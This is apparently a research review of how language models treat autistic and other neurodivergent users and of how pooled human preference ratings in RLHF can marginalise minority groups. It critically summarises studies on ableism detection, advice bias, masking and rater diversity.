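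Understanding AAL and writing it are therefore separate goals, and understanding it has much wider support. Models probably need more natural AAL in their training data to understand it, but Deas and colleagues warn that collecting it without speakers' consent could put the speakers' privacy at risk. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) drew on transcripts of ten focus groups in Harlem. The big corpora lack this kind of everyday speech, but the participants were talking about grief and loss, and they might not want a company to train a chatbot on what they said.

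## Autistic people and language models

Unlike African American Language, autistic people's writing has no grammar of its own, so nobody knows what share of any training corpus autistic people wrote. Even so, researchers have tested the claim about cognitive styles more thoroughly for autism than for any other kind of neurodivergence. They have measured how models label text about autistic people, how they imitate autistic people and how they advise them, but almost always without changing the training data.

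### Who writes about autism

Clinicians, relatives and autistic people all write about autism, often from different perspectives. Much clinical writing follows the medical model, which defines autism as a deficit to diagnose and treat. Many autistic writers prefer the idea of neurodiversity, in which autism is one of several valid kinds of mind. A model trained mainly on clinical text could misrepresent autistic people even while giving a lot of accurate information about autism.

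Researchers have found stereotypes about autism in language models but haven't counted their sources. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Brandsen and others that found such stereotypes in embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. They presumably came from the training text, but they could have come from journalists, film fans or worried parents as easily as from doctors.

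Wording is only a rough clue to whether a writer is autistic. In one survey of autistic American adults, 87% preferred "autistic person" to "person with autism", but many people who aren't autistic also use "autistic person". "Aspie", from Asperger's syndrome, can be a friendly name among autistic people and an insult from an outsider.

Clinicians sometimes judge a model's answers as well as supplying training text. *TD-DPO* (2026) describes preference training for a model that plays the doctor in autism therapy. The researchers tested the model in conversations with a simulated autistic child built from recordings of real children. The three experts in the human evaluation were all autism therapists. They are well placed to judge therapy, but an autistic adult might have objected to different answers than they did.

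### What counts as an insult

In *AUTALIC*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 2,400 Reddit sentences to test whether programs can recognise ableist language about autism, meaning language that devalues autistic people or treats them as needing to be fixed. The sentences came from 192 forums, and four of the five largest sources were forums for autistic people or about autism. Nine student volunteers, at least three of them neurodivergent, labelled the sentences in teams of three after learning about the history of prejudice against autistic people. By majority vote, the teams labelled about 10% of the sentences as ableist.

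The volunteers often disagreed. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.25. Of 100 heavily disputed posts, 48 used medical terms or stereotypes. For example, someone who calls autistic people "low-functioning" may be dismissing them, or may be an autistic person repeating a doctor's words while asking for help.

The language models did worse, with F1 scores on simple prompts ranging from 0.09 for Llama 3 to 0.59 for DeepSeek. F1 combines the share of ableist sentences a program catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect program scores 1. In one check, Llama 3 flagged 42 sentences that the human annotators had unanimously cleared, and 29 of them came from discussions within the autistic community. When one writer criticised the American organisation Autism Speaks for portraying autistic people as broken,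 the models treated the criticism as an attack on autistic people. A forum moderated by such a model could delete autistic people's complaints about prejudice.

*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland et al., 2025) found that four small models relied on individual words. They flagged "aspie" even when writers used it for themselves, but did not flag sentences that called autism an illness or a deficit. Giving the models 58 examples in which people had labelled such language ableist did not fix this. One would expect this pattern if the models had learned about autism mostly from medical text, but the researchers could not inspect the training data.

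*AUTALIC* reports one experiment that did change a model's training data. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, was trained on 80% of the dataset and tested on the rest. Its F1 score rose from 0.43 to 0.90. That score is remarkably high for a task on which people agree so little, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that the trained model still raised many false alarms. At most, the result shows that a model can learn one group of annotators' idea of ableism from about 1,900 examples.

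### Giving autistic annotators more weight

A majority vote can bury the view of the one autistic person on a team. For Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2026), in *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, the remedy was to give some of the *AUTALIC* annotators more influence. Each annotator took a questionnaire on autistic traits, another on attitudes to autistic people, and a timed test of unconscious bias. The researchers rescaled each result to run from 0 to 1, with higher values for more autistic traits, more acceptance and less bias, and averaged the three into a trust score R. Then

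weight = R / (average R in the annotator's team),

final score = Σ(weight × label) / Σ weight,

where the label is 1 for ableist and 0 for not. A final score above 0.5 makes the sentence ableist.

The weights ranged from 0.881 to 1.168. In a team of three they add up to 3, so the most trusted annotator has at most 39% of the vote (1.168/3), and two annotators who agree will always outvote the third. Weighting can therefore change a sentence's label only in unusual cases, such as a tie after one annotator has given no usable answer.

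The reported effect is correspondingly small. Across 56 combinations of model and prompt, the models' agreement with the human labels fell by an average of 0.012 on the kappa scale. Agreement fell in 84% of the combinations, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Weighting by autistic traits alone made no significant difference. The paper concludes that majority voting consistently underweights autistic and autism-accepting views. This is plausible in general, but the weighting scheme barely tests it.

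The autistic annotators also disagreed with one another. The three whose questionnaire scores fell in the clinical range for autism had a kappa of 0.208 among themselves. The group with the most bias against autism had a kappa of only 0.016, but one member gave non-neutral labels to 99.3% of the sentences, compared with 28% to 44% for everyone else. That person may have been careless or misunderstood the task.

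*Beyond Keywords* reported that models reproduce the labels of biased annotators better than those of autistic annotators. The 2026 results give that finding little support. When Rizvi and colleagues told models to answer as an autistic person and compared the answers with those of five groups of annotators, only one of the ten differences between groups was statistically significant. Agreement was poor even with the most trusted group, at 0.112.

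Two autistic annotators explained their reasoning on 15 sentences, and the researchers compared their explanations with the models'. One sentence asked whether "autism speak" used to be good. The annotators recognised a sincere question about Autism Speaks, while Mistral NeMo interpreted it as being about the way autistic people talk. On ambiguous sentences, the annotators considered several readings without settling on one, but most models labelled the sentences anti-autistic. Some of these mistakes come from missing knowledge about the community, which better instructions won't supply, though 15 sentences are too few to show how common such mistakes are.

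### Rewriting a sentence in an autistic voice

A companion study from May 2026 relates more closely to the claim about cognitive style than labelling insults does. Rizvi and colleagues gave models sentences from *AUTALIC* and asked for two versions of each, one as an autistic person would write it and one as a neurotypical person would. They told the models to make the autistic version sound like someone talking to other autistic people and to keep the original meaning in both.

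The analysis covered 13,274 valid pairs from seven models. The researchers compared each version with the original using ROUGE-1, which measures how many individual words two texts share, and cosine similarity, which compares their meanings. Both measures equal 1 for identical texts. Word overlap was 0.019 lower for the autistic versions, but similarity of meaning did not differ significantly (p = 0.220).

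The gap in word overlap was statistically significant, with a p-value of about 4 in 10²⁰, but even a trivial difference can be significant in a very large sample. For a paired comparison of this size, that p-value corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.08, below the 0.2 that researchers usually call small. The models changed roughly two more words in every hundred.

Changing more words may not be a fault. The prompt told the models to adapt the voice, so a version that changed nothing would have failed the task despite overlapping perfectly with the original. The original writers' neurotypes are unknown, but many of the sentences came from autism forums. If an autistic person wrote the original, the ideal autistic version might be identical to it, and the neurotypical version should change more.

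Some of the extra words came from commentary around the rewrites. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 often introduced a rewritten sentence or described how they would approach it. The words most often added to the autistic versions included "sentence", "rewritten", "reasoning" and "okay". The prompt encouraged this commentary by asking for a brief explanation and for the results in an Excel file.

The study's other main finding is that most models gave nearly the same output for both personas, which would make asking for an autistic voice pointless, but the reported figures don't clearly support it. The average similarity between the two versions was 0.66, well short of identical. The highest figure, 0.991, is for LLaMA Guard 3, a safety classifier that the researchers had left out of the rewriting analysis. Mistral NeMo supposedly left the autistic version blank, yet its similarity is 0.859, which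 is difficult to explain. The study also lacks a baseline for how much two attempts at the *same* persona would differ, so nobody can tell whether 0.66 is high or low.

Rizvi and colleagues argue that safety training on majority preferences makes a model's picture of minority styles more stereotyped, and that more intensive training worsens the effect. The theory is reasonable, since a reward model trained on pooled ratings can push out a minority's preferred answers. But the study didn't compare any model before and after such training. Its models came from different developers and differed in size, training text and tuning, any of which could explain why one did worse than another. The researchers also cite GPT-OSS 20B, a safety model, as the least faithful to the originals, although they had excluded its rewrites as invalid.

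All seven models were small open ones, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A much larger commercial model might write two distinct and convincing versions, or two distinct caricatures. Counting words wouldn't show which it had done, and the researchers acknowledge that autistic readers would have to judge whether a version sounds authentic. Impersonation is also an indirect test, as it is when researchers ask models to speak for a race or gender. A model could be bad at sounding autistic and still understand autistic users well.

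*AttuneBench* (2026) provides a little evidence on whether models perform differently with autistic people. It scored models on emotional intelligence in conversations with real people. Scores were almost the same in 43 conversations with people who reported autism, ADHD or both as in 107 conversations with people who reported no diagnosis, with an average difference of 0.25 points that was not statistically significant. This counts against a large performance gap, but only five participants reported any diagnosis, which is too few to represent autistic users.

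### Advice for users who say they are autistic

Wohn and colleagues tested what happens when a user mentions being autistic while asking for advice. They wrote a dilemma to match each of 12 stereotypes, including that autistic people are introverted, obsessive or uninterested in romance. In the introversion dilemma, a tired worker asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, then wrote variations, giving 120 dilemmas per stereotype.

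The researchers first confirmed that the dilemmas worked. They added a line such as "I have poor social skills" or its opposite and checked that the advice changed, which it did significantly in 64 of 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Then they compared the advice with and without a statement that the user was autistic. In all, they collected about 345,000 answers. They measured each change as

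gap = |P(autism disclosed) − P(not disclosed)| / the larger of the two,

where P is how often the model recommended a given option. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining the invitation 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% when the user didn't. Its gap is therefore (74.4 − 15.5)/74.4, or 0.79.

| What models recommended more often after disclosure | Stereotype tested | Largest gap among the six models |
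|---|---|---|
| Declining a social invitation | Introverted | 0.79 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Sticking with a familiar favourite | Obsessive | 0.73 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Staying home instead of going on a date | Aromantic | 0.40 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Avoiding a confrontation | Dangerous | 0.20 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

Disclosure had a significant effect in 36 of the 72 combinations. For invitations, the effect appeared in all six models, which on average became 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining. Disclosure hardly affected answers to dilemmas about intelligence, honesty or meanness, where no gap exceeded 0.06.

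Stereotypes explain only part of this. If the effect of disclosing autism came simply from a stereotype of introversion, it should have been largest in the same dilemmas where saying "I'm introverted" had the largest effect. Averaged across all the stereotypes, the correlation between the effect of disclosing autism and the effect of stating the stereotyped trait was between 0.01 and 0.33, depending on the model. The stereotype that autistic people are dangerous would also presumably imply that they confront strangers, but the models advised them not to. General caution towards anyone who mentions a disability would fit much of the pattern. Testing that would require comparing autism with other disclosures, such as deafness or a bad back, which the experiment didn't include.

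The size of the effect is convincing, but whether it is harmful depends on the person. Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults about the results. Advice against asking someone out made one participant furious, while another thought it made sense. One valued caution that might prevent burnout, but another said the advice "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics". Several viewed a recommendation more favorably after reading the model's explanation, which may have been sound or only persuasive.

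Most participants would still disclose their autism when asking for personal advice, because advice that ignored it could be useless to them. Some suggested describing a specific need instead. For example, "I find noisy bars exhausting" can lead a model to suggest a quieter evening, with fewer assumptions about dating or trying new films.

### Do models believe more myths than people?

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) compared 178 people in Spain with versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini from May 2025. The people and the models judged the same 28 statements, made up of 10 facts and 18 myths, such as that autistic people have no empathy. The paper reports error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models, and concludes that the models endorse more myths.

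The reported error rate of 36.2% doesn't match the paper's own results for each statement. In those results, people accepted about 22% of the myths and failed to accept about 28% of the facts, for an overall error rate near 24%. The reported figure is much closer to their average rate of agreement with all the statements, true and false, which is about 37%. Agreement with true statements may therefore have been counted as error.

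If the models' 44.8% is also an agreement rate, they could have accepted every fact and only about 14% of the myths, which would make their answers more accurate than the people's. The paper doesn't give the models' answers to each statement, so readers can't check this, and the headline comparison shouldn't count as evidence that either group is better informed.

### The double empathy problem

Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, proposed the double empathy problem, the theory that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. According to this theory, conversations fail because the two sides communicate and read social cues differently, whereas in the older deficit view they fail because the autistic person lacks social skill. Research supports the often overlooked half of Milton's theory, showing that non-autistic people can struggle to recognise autistic people's facial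 expressions or work out what they are thinking, and often form less favourable attitudes towards them.

If autistic people simply lacked social skill, two autistic people together should have the worst conversations. If the trouble comes from a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people, mixed pairs should fare worst and two autistic people should get on fairly well.

*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) looked at which theory a model's stories resemble. The researchers had GPT-4o mini play four college students who had one afternoon to finish a group assignment. In each simulation, one student was autistic and the others knew it. The researchers ran 120 simulations, rotating which student was autistic, and questioned both characters after each conversation.

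The non-autistic characters reported difficulties after 58% of conversations with an autistic partner and 43% of conversations with another non-autistic one. When asked specifically about difficulties caused by the partner's autism, they reported them after only 35%. The model may have learned to avoid openly attributing difficulties to autism while still writing scenes in which autistic people are harder to work with.

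Autistic characters reported in 76% of cases that they had difficulties because their partner was non-autistic. In 77% of cases, non-autistic characters said they treated autistic partners differently, usually by being patient, checking on them or simplifying things, and the autistic characters were grateful. Park and colleagues conclude that the model portrays autistic people as socially dependent and everyone else as bearing the burden of making things work.

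The wording of the questions probably exaggerated this. Asking a character whether it treated someone differently because of autism strongly suggests that it did, and every character already knew who was autistic. The significance tests also treat hundreds of answers as independent, though many came from the same simulated afternoon. Each group had only one autistic member, so the simulations can't show whether the model would make a conversation between two autistic characters easy or disastrous.

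Still, the double empathy problem suggests that a model trained mostly on non-autistic people's writing may misinterpret autistic users in the same way that non-autistic people do. If so, more text by autistic people should help, while more text about them by non-autistic people who misunderstand them could make the problem worse.

### Masking and the instruction not to recommend it

Many autistic people mask, or camouflage, their traits to pass as non-autistic, for instance by rehearsing small talk or suppressing repetitive movements. Masking can help someone keep a job or avoid bullying, but researchers link it to poor mental health, including suicidal thoughts. Some argue that masking is hardly a free choice when the alternative is stigma. A chatbot that coaches people to seem non-autistic could therefore add to the strain on them, even when they ask for the coaching.

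Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, tested whether models give such advice. They put 24 questions to a GPT-5 chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some questions were bait, including one from a worker who wanted to act "more normal" in meetings. The models answered each question with no system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model), with a prompt describing a neurodivergent user, and with that description plus four instructions, one of which was not to advise masking. With four user profiles (autism, ADHD, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD), this produced 576 answers.

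Two language models scored every answer for how strongly it encouraged masking, from 0 to 4.

| Model | No system prompt | User's profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 chat model | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The scores fell by 44% and 36% with the full instructions but barely changed with the profile alone. The models used the profile mostly to change the form of their answers. They added headings, wrote longer steps and cut softening words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" by more than 75%. So a model can adapt its wording to a user's possible preference for direct language, based on one line of description, and still advise that user to blend in.

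The 36–44% fall shows, unsurprisingly, that models mostly follow an instruction not to recommend masking. The scores were low to begin with and fell by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Elsewhere, the paper gives different final scores, of 0.29 and 0.40. No neurodivergent person rated the answers, so we don't know whether users would have preferred the new ones. The worker with the meetings, for example, might like to hear that the boss is the problem, but might also need to know soon what "read the room" means.

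The sample is also smaller than it looks, because without a system prompt the models received the same input for all four profiles. The 192 baseline answers therefore came from only 48 distinct combinations of model and question. The finding about the profile alone is still useful to companies, because it suggests that describing the user to a model won't replace giving it instructions.

### ADHD, dyslexia and the benefits users report

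There is much less research on other kinds of neurodivergence. Gupta and Buryi included ADHD and dyslexia in their profiles but pooled the results, and *AttuneBench* combined ADHD with autism. Most other work has tested tools. Gupta and Buryi describe a study of ChatGPT as an aid in ADHD therapy, which found possible advantages along with concerns about privacy and culture. They also describe LaMPost, a 2022 program that helped adults with dyslexia write emails. Its users were interested, but the language models of the time weren't good enough.

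None of this work measured how people with ADHD or dyslexia appear in training data. Dyslexia might be easier to study first, because a quality filter that penalises misspelling could remove some dyslexic writers' unedited text. But spellcheckers remove many of the errors that would identify such text, and a model trained on billions of ordinary typing errors may handle misspelled questions well.

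Many neurodivergent people already find language models helpful. Çarık and others studied 61 Reddit communities and identified 20 uses, including managing emotions, communicating and getting work done. Users also complained that the default answers were too neurotypical, and wrote their own standing instructions to change them. In a study by Jang and others, autistic workers who wanted advice about communication at work preferred a chatbot to a person, partly because it was convenient and its answers were structured. Specialists who read the advice were less impressed and thought some of it could be misleading.

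Park and colleagues cite benefits for people who have difficulty speaking. Communication devices that use language models reduced the physical and mental effort of composing a message. In another project, a system for autistic children who speak very little took some of the pressure off their parents to lead conversations. A tool can be useful and still fit some people badly, so these benefits don't refute the argument about narrow norms. But withholding the tools until the data improves would deny people these benefits.

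### How to test the data itself

Apart from the small BERT experiment, these studies examined finished models. They can show that a model gives autistic users different advice, but the cause could be the training text, the ratings, a developer's safety rules or the wording of the prompt.

A direct test could use the same design as for African American Language, but continue training an existing model on equal-sized sets of text instead of training one from scratch. In some sets, autistic people would have written 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the text. In others, the same shares would consist of writing about autism by clinicians and relatives. Comparing sets within the first group would show the effect of autistic people's share, and comparing the two groups would separate the effects of underrepresentation from those of misrepresentation.

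The hardest part would be finding suitable text. Posts from autism forums are mostly about autism, so a model trained on them might learn the subject but not the style. It would be better to ask autistic volunteers for their writing on cookery, software or football, and to match it with other people's writing on the same subjects. The volunteers would have to vary widely, or the model would learn the habits of a few prolific writers.

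Autistic users, and others for comparison, would then talk to each version without knowing which it was, and rate how well it had understood them. The researchers could also repeat the tests of disclosure and in-group language. If the mismatch theory is right, autistic users' ratings should rise with the share of text written by autistic people, and rise less or not at all with the share written by clinicians. If the versions did not differ, that would count against the claim that data composition disadvantages this cognitive style, at least for shares of up to 10%.

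Testing the theory about safety training would take fewer resources. Researchers would take a model whose developer has released a copy from each stage of training and have every copy rewrite the same sentences. If the two personas are distinct before preference training and become alike after it, preference training is the likely cause. If they are just as alike beforehand, the cause must be the training text or the first round of tuning.

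## Whose ratings train the model

Training on pooled ratings can make a model stop giving the answer a minority prefers. How often the model still gives that answer depends partly on how strongly developers penalise it for departing from its earlier behaviour.

### From four to one to a million to one

Suppose raters compare two answers to a question, and 80% prefer answer A while 20% prefer answer B. A standard reward model then learns a score difference, r_A − r_B, of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

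In the usual procedure, which *MPO* (2025) summarises, developers then tune the language model to maximise

average score − β × drift.

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started (technically, the KL divergence), and β is the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the starting odds by a factor that grows as β shrinks:

new odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

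If the model starts at 50/50, the starting odds are 1. At β = 1 the factor is e^(ln 4) = 4, so the model gives B 20% of the time. At β = 0.1 the factor is 4^10, so B appears about once in a million answers.

| Penalty strength β | Odds of A over B | How often the model gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 256 to 1 | 0.39% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.0001% |

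The result at β = 1 depends on the 50/50 start. Suppose B's style was rare in the training text, so the model initially produced B only 5% of the time. Training on the ratings would then raise the odds against B from 19:1 to 76:1, reducing B's share to 1.3%, even though raters chose B four times as often as the model initially produced it.

### Tuning models on one group's ratings

The formula treats raters as interchangeable. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters who the raters are in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom judged five answers to questions about gender. Participants rated every answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The answers left plenty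 of room for disagreement because they came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes instructed to reply as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

The raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, and some of the disagreement followed group lines. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. If 30% of women called an answer toxic, about 26% of men would. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters. If half the White raters found an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of Black raters would. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other a good deal. Agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

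The researchers then tuned separate copies of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better-rated and worse-rated answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o mini scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Whose ratings | Quality scored | Difference between the tuned models |
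|---|---|---|
| Women's rather than men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' rather than conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White rather than Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small. GPT-4o mini marked each output as emotionally aware or not, so 0.046 means roughly five more outputs in every hundred. Changing the training algorithm had a bigger effect than changing the raters. DPO cut toxicity by 0.139 more than a rival method called GRPO did, about four times the difference between women's and men's ratings.

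This is better causal evidence than most studies of dataset composition offer, because the questions, the starting models and the number of ratings stayed the same while the raters changed. The scores for emotional awareness are harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini scored the models tuned on White raters' judgements higher, but Black raters had applied a different standard and weren't asked to judge the outputs. The models tuned on Black raters' judgements might have scored lower even if they were better at what those raters value. The researchers checked GPT-4o mini against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but that doesn't show whether its standard is closer to one group's than another's.

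The experiment also covered only questions about gender, so we can't learn from it whose ratings would change a model's advice on other subjects, such as how bluntly to word an email. It included only 138 Black raters who, with five answers each, supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Before tuning, two of the seven models scored about as well as guessing on a standard general-knowledge test.

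### The people who build the datasets

In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) found no clear link between developers' identities and the bias of programs that label Bengali text as positive or negative. They trained 38 of these programs by combining each of 19 public datasets with each of two base models, then tested them on sentences that expressed different identities.

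Some of the cues were subtle, such as the word for water. Bengali speakers in Bangladesh usually call it *pani*, and those in India usually call it *jol*. On a scale where 1 is fully positive, one program scored the sentence "Water is an important element of the environment" 0.98 with *pani* and 0.11 with *jol*. Overall, 61% of the programs favoured male identities and 24% favoured female ones. The percentages for Muslim and Hindu identities were the same.

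Developers of 12 of the datasets answered a survey about their own backgrounds. The direction of a program's bias was not significantly related to the gender (p = 0.77), religion (p = 0.27) or nationality (p = 1.0) of its dataset's developers. But most of these developers were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi, so the test had few others to compare them with and could easily have missed a real effect. The developers also may not have written or labelled the text in their datasets.

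Two of the datasets produced programs that favoured women when Das and colleagues used a multilingual base model, but men when they used one trained specifically on Bengali. A dataset's effect therefore depends on what the base model learned earlier, and replacing the dataset's developers wouldn't necessarily remove the bias.

### What to do when raters disagree

Developers who recruit a varied group of raters still have to turn conflicting ratings into training data. Ali and colleagues compared five ways to do this.

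| Treatment of the ratings for each answer | Change in toxicity after tuning |
|---|---|
| Keep them all | −0.242 |
| Take the average | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater at random | −0.146 |
| Use only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement among raters contains information about safety, and that majority voting discards it along with minority perspectives.

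The amount of data can't fully explain the differences between these methods. Each answer had 3.1 raters on average, so keeping every rating leaves 5,475 toxicity ratings, while the other methods leave at most 1,761. Averaging leaves 1,761 and did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Requiring full agreement leaves only about 260, which could by itself explain that method's poor result.

Averaging is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' own explanation. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3, so the average conceals the disagreement that supposedly carries the signal. Averaging does use every rater's judgement, which cancels out some individual error. Majority voting often didn't, because three or so raters with five options can easily all choose differently, and the researchers broke ties at random. Breaking such a tie amounts to picking one rater, and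 majority voting performed about as well as picking one rater outright.

The experiment is a good reason to avoid majority voting with three raters and a five-point scale, but it is weak evidence that minority views made the models safer. It measured toxicity, so it doesn't show whether the outvoted raters preferred the results.

Developers sometimes discard a minority's preferred answer only because they keep one answer per question. If a chatbot in Malaysia is asked when the country became independent, it could say 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not, without having to choose between them. For each of 107 questions, three participants judged three answers. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers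 each had majority support, so keeping only one would discard an answer that most raters accepted.

The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The 79% therefore reflects how readily people accept an answer, and it can't show that shared cultural perspectives lie behind their choices. Their written explanations are better evidence of that. A standard reward model also favors a single answer less strongly than a one-winner rule does, because it gives equally popular answers equal scores.

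Even so, asking raters which answers they find acceptable is an easy improvement. In the 80/20 example, a forced choice can't show whether the people who chose A would mind getting B. If most of them would be just as happy with B, the model can give B far more often and leave the majority almost as satisfied.

### Asking more people

Some researchers have tried to widen the pool of raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on topics they chose, including some that mattered to them personally or divided their communities. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

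Each rating comes with a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can see which people are worse off when they pool the ratings. Participants mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether it should reflect their values, with widely spread answers that averaged 54.

The dataset includes samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. But Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the participants as a whole are disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them speak English. The standard profile questions include religion, education and employment, but not disability or neurodivergence. Even a perfectly representative sample of 300 would include only six people from a group that makes up 2%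 of the population.

A minority can still be outvoted in a representative sample. If a population splits 80/20 over which of two responses is better, so will a perfect sample, and a pooled reward model will again learn a reward difference of ln 4 in favor of the majority's choice. Wider recruitment helps when the earlier raters didn't represent the population, or when developers use the raters' profiles to do something other than pool the ratings.

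### Raters can choose only what they see

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out another obstacle, which is that people can only choose among the replies they are shown. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement may want a reply that draws on their faith. If all the replies are secular, they have to pick one of those, and the dataset records a preference for a secular reply.

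To find out how often this happens, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, each with four replies to choose from. One reply was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the other three so that two reflected opposite values, such as traditional and secular, and one was balanced. Preferences varied widely within every country.

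The researchers then put the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the side of secular values and self-expression (putting personal autonomy ahead of economic and physical security). Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. That figure may be too low, because the main analysis left out every case in which a participant chose the Llama reply, so people who liked what models usually write had less influence on the result. This exclusion is less likely to explain why the models' own scores covered such a narrow range.

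When a model's replies are too similar, raters are limited in what they can teach it. When a model independently wrote four replies to the same request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. The PRISM conversations include answers from 21 models, but even these were too similar for four standard methods to reliably teach a model the less common values.

As a simple remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", and the proportion of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%. Replies from one model prompted this way were better for teaching these values than independent replies from all 21 models. The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which holds 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. The improvement also shows that the models could already write the missing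 answers but didn't by default.

A model may write some groups' preferred answers badly, though. African American Language is already rare in preference data, and a speaker offered a clumsy imitation of it will probably choose the standard English reply. The dataset then records a preference for standard English, even though the speaker may only have disliked the imitation. To avoid this, developers could ask members of the group to write some of the options.

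### Training for the worst-served group

Developers could judge a model by how well it serves its least satisfied group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues from a theorem that one reward model can't represent groups with different preferences, and proposes a separate reward model for each. Developers then tune a single language model to maximise

the lowest group's average score − β × drift.

The idea comes from an egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. Under this rule, a policy is judged by its effect on whoever gains least.

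Suppose the two groups in the 80/20 example care equally about getting their preferred answer, and the model can't distinguish users in one group from users in the other. The model that does best for the worst-served group then gives each answer half the time, however small the minority is. The table compares this policy with two others.

| Policy | Majority users who get A | Minority users who get B | All users who get their preference |
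|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Give B 20% of the time | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Serve the worst-served group | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Equality requires a large sacrifice here because A and B have nothing in common. The rule is more attractive when some answer suits both groups. In one experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted concise text. A short, positive review satisfies both groups, but training a model to follow the majority's scores does little to make its reviews short.

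In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated that experiment with minorities of different sizes. The method served smaller minorities worse, and a minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. This happens because each group's reward model learns only from that group's ratings. The guaranteed upper limit on the model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings, so the limit for a group that gives 200 ratings is about seven times as high as for a group that gives 10,000. Developers may therefore try hard to please a small group and still have a poor idea of what it wants.

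The 20% figure comes from one small experiment, and other tasks may need more or less. But it's discouraging for most of the groups discussed so far. Speakers of African American Language are about 9% of Americans, for example, so a sample matched to the US population would fall well short of 20%.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose a remedy that uses what groups have in common. Their reward model learns from everyone's ratings to recognise a set of traits, which might include politeness or brevity, and uses a group's own ratings only to learn how much that group values each trait. For example, the model can learn what a concise answer looks like from ten thousand raters, then learn from a few hundred members of a group that they prefer concise answers. This resembles Rolf and colleagues' formula for a group's error, in which one part shrinks with examples from anyone and another shrinks only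 with the group's own. In tests on film reviews, mathematics and short dialogues, the method improved on worst-group training by up to 20% in win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins.

The gain depends on the groups sharing the traits. For example, some autistic users might care whether a reply contains a figure of speech that could be taken literally. If other raters don't care about this, their ratings contain no information about that trait, and the model has to learn it from the small group alone.

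Both methods also place each rater in exactly one group, based either on recorded identities or on software that clusters people who make similar choices. A Black autistic woman would have to be counted as Black, autistic or a woman, but not as all three. *MPO* adds that worst-group training can be unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

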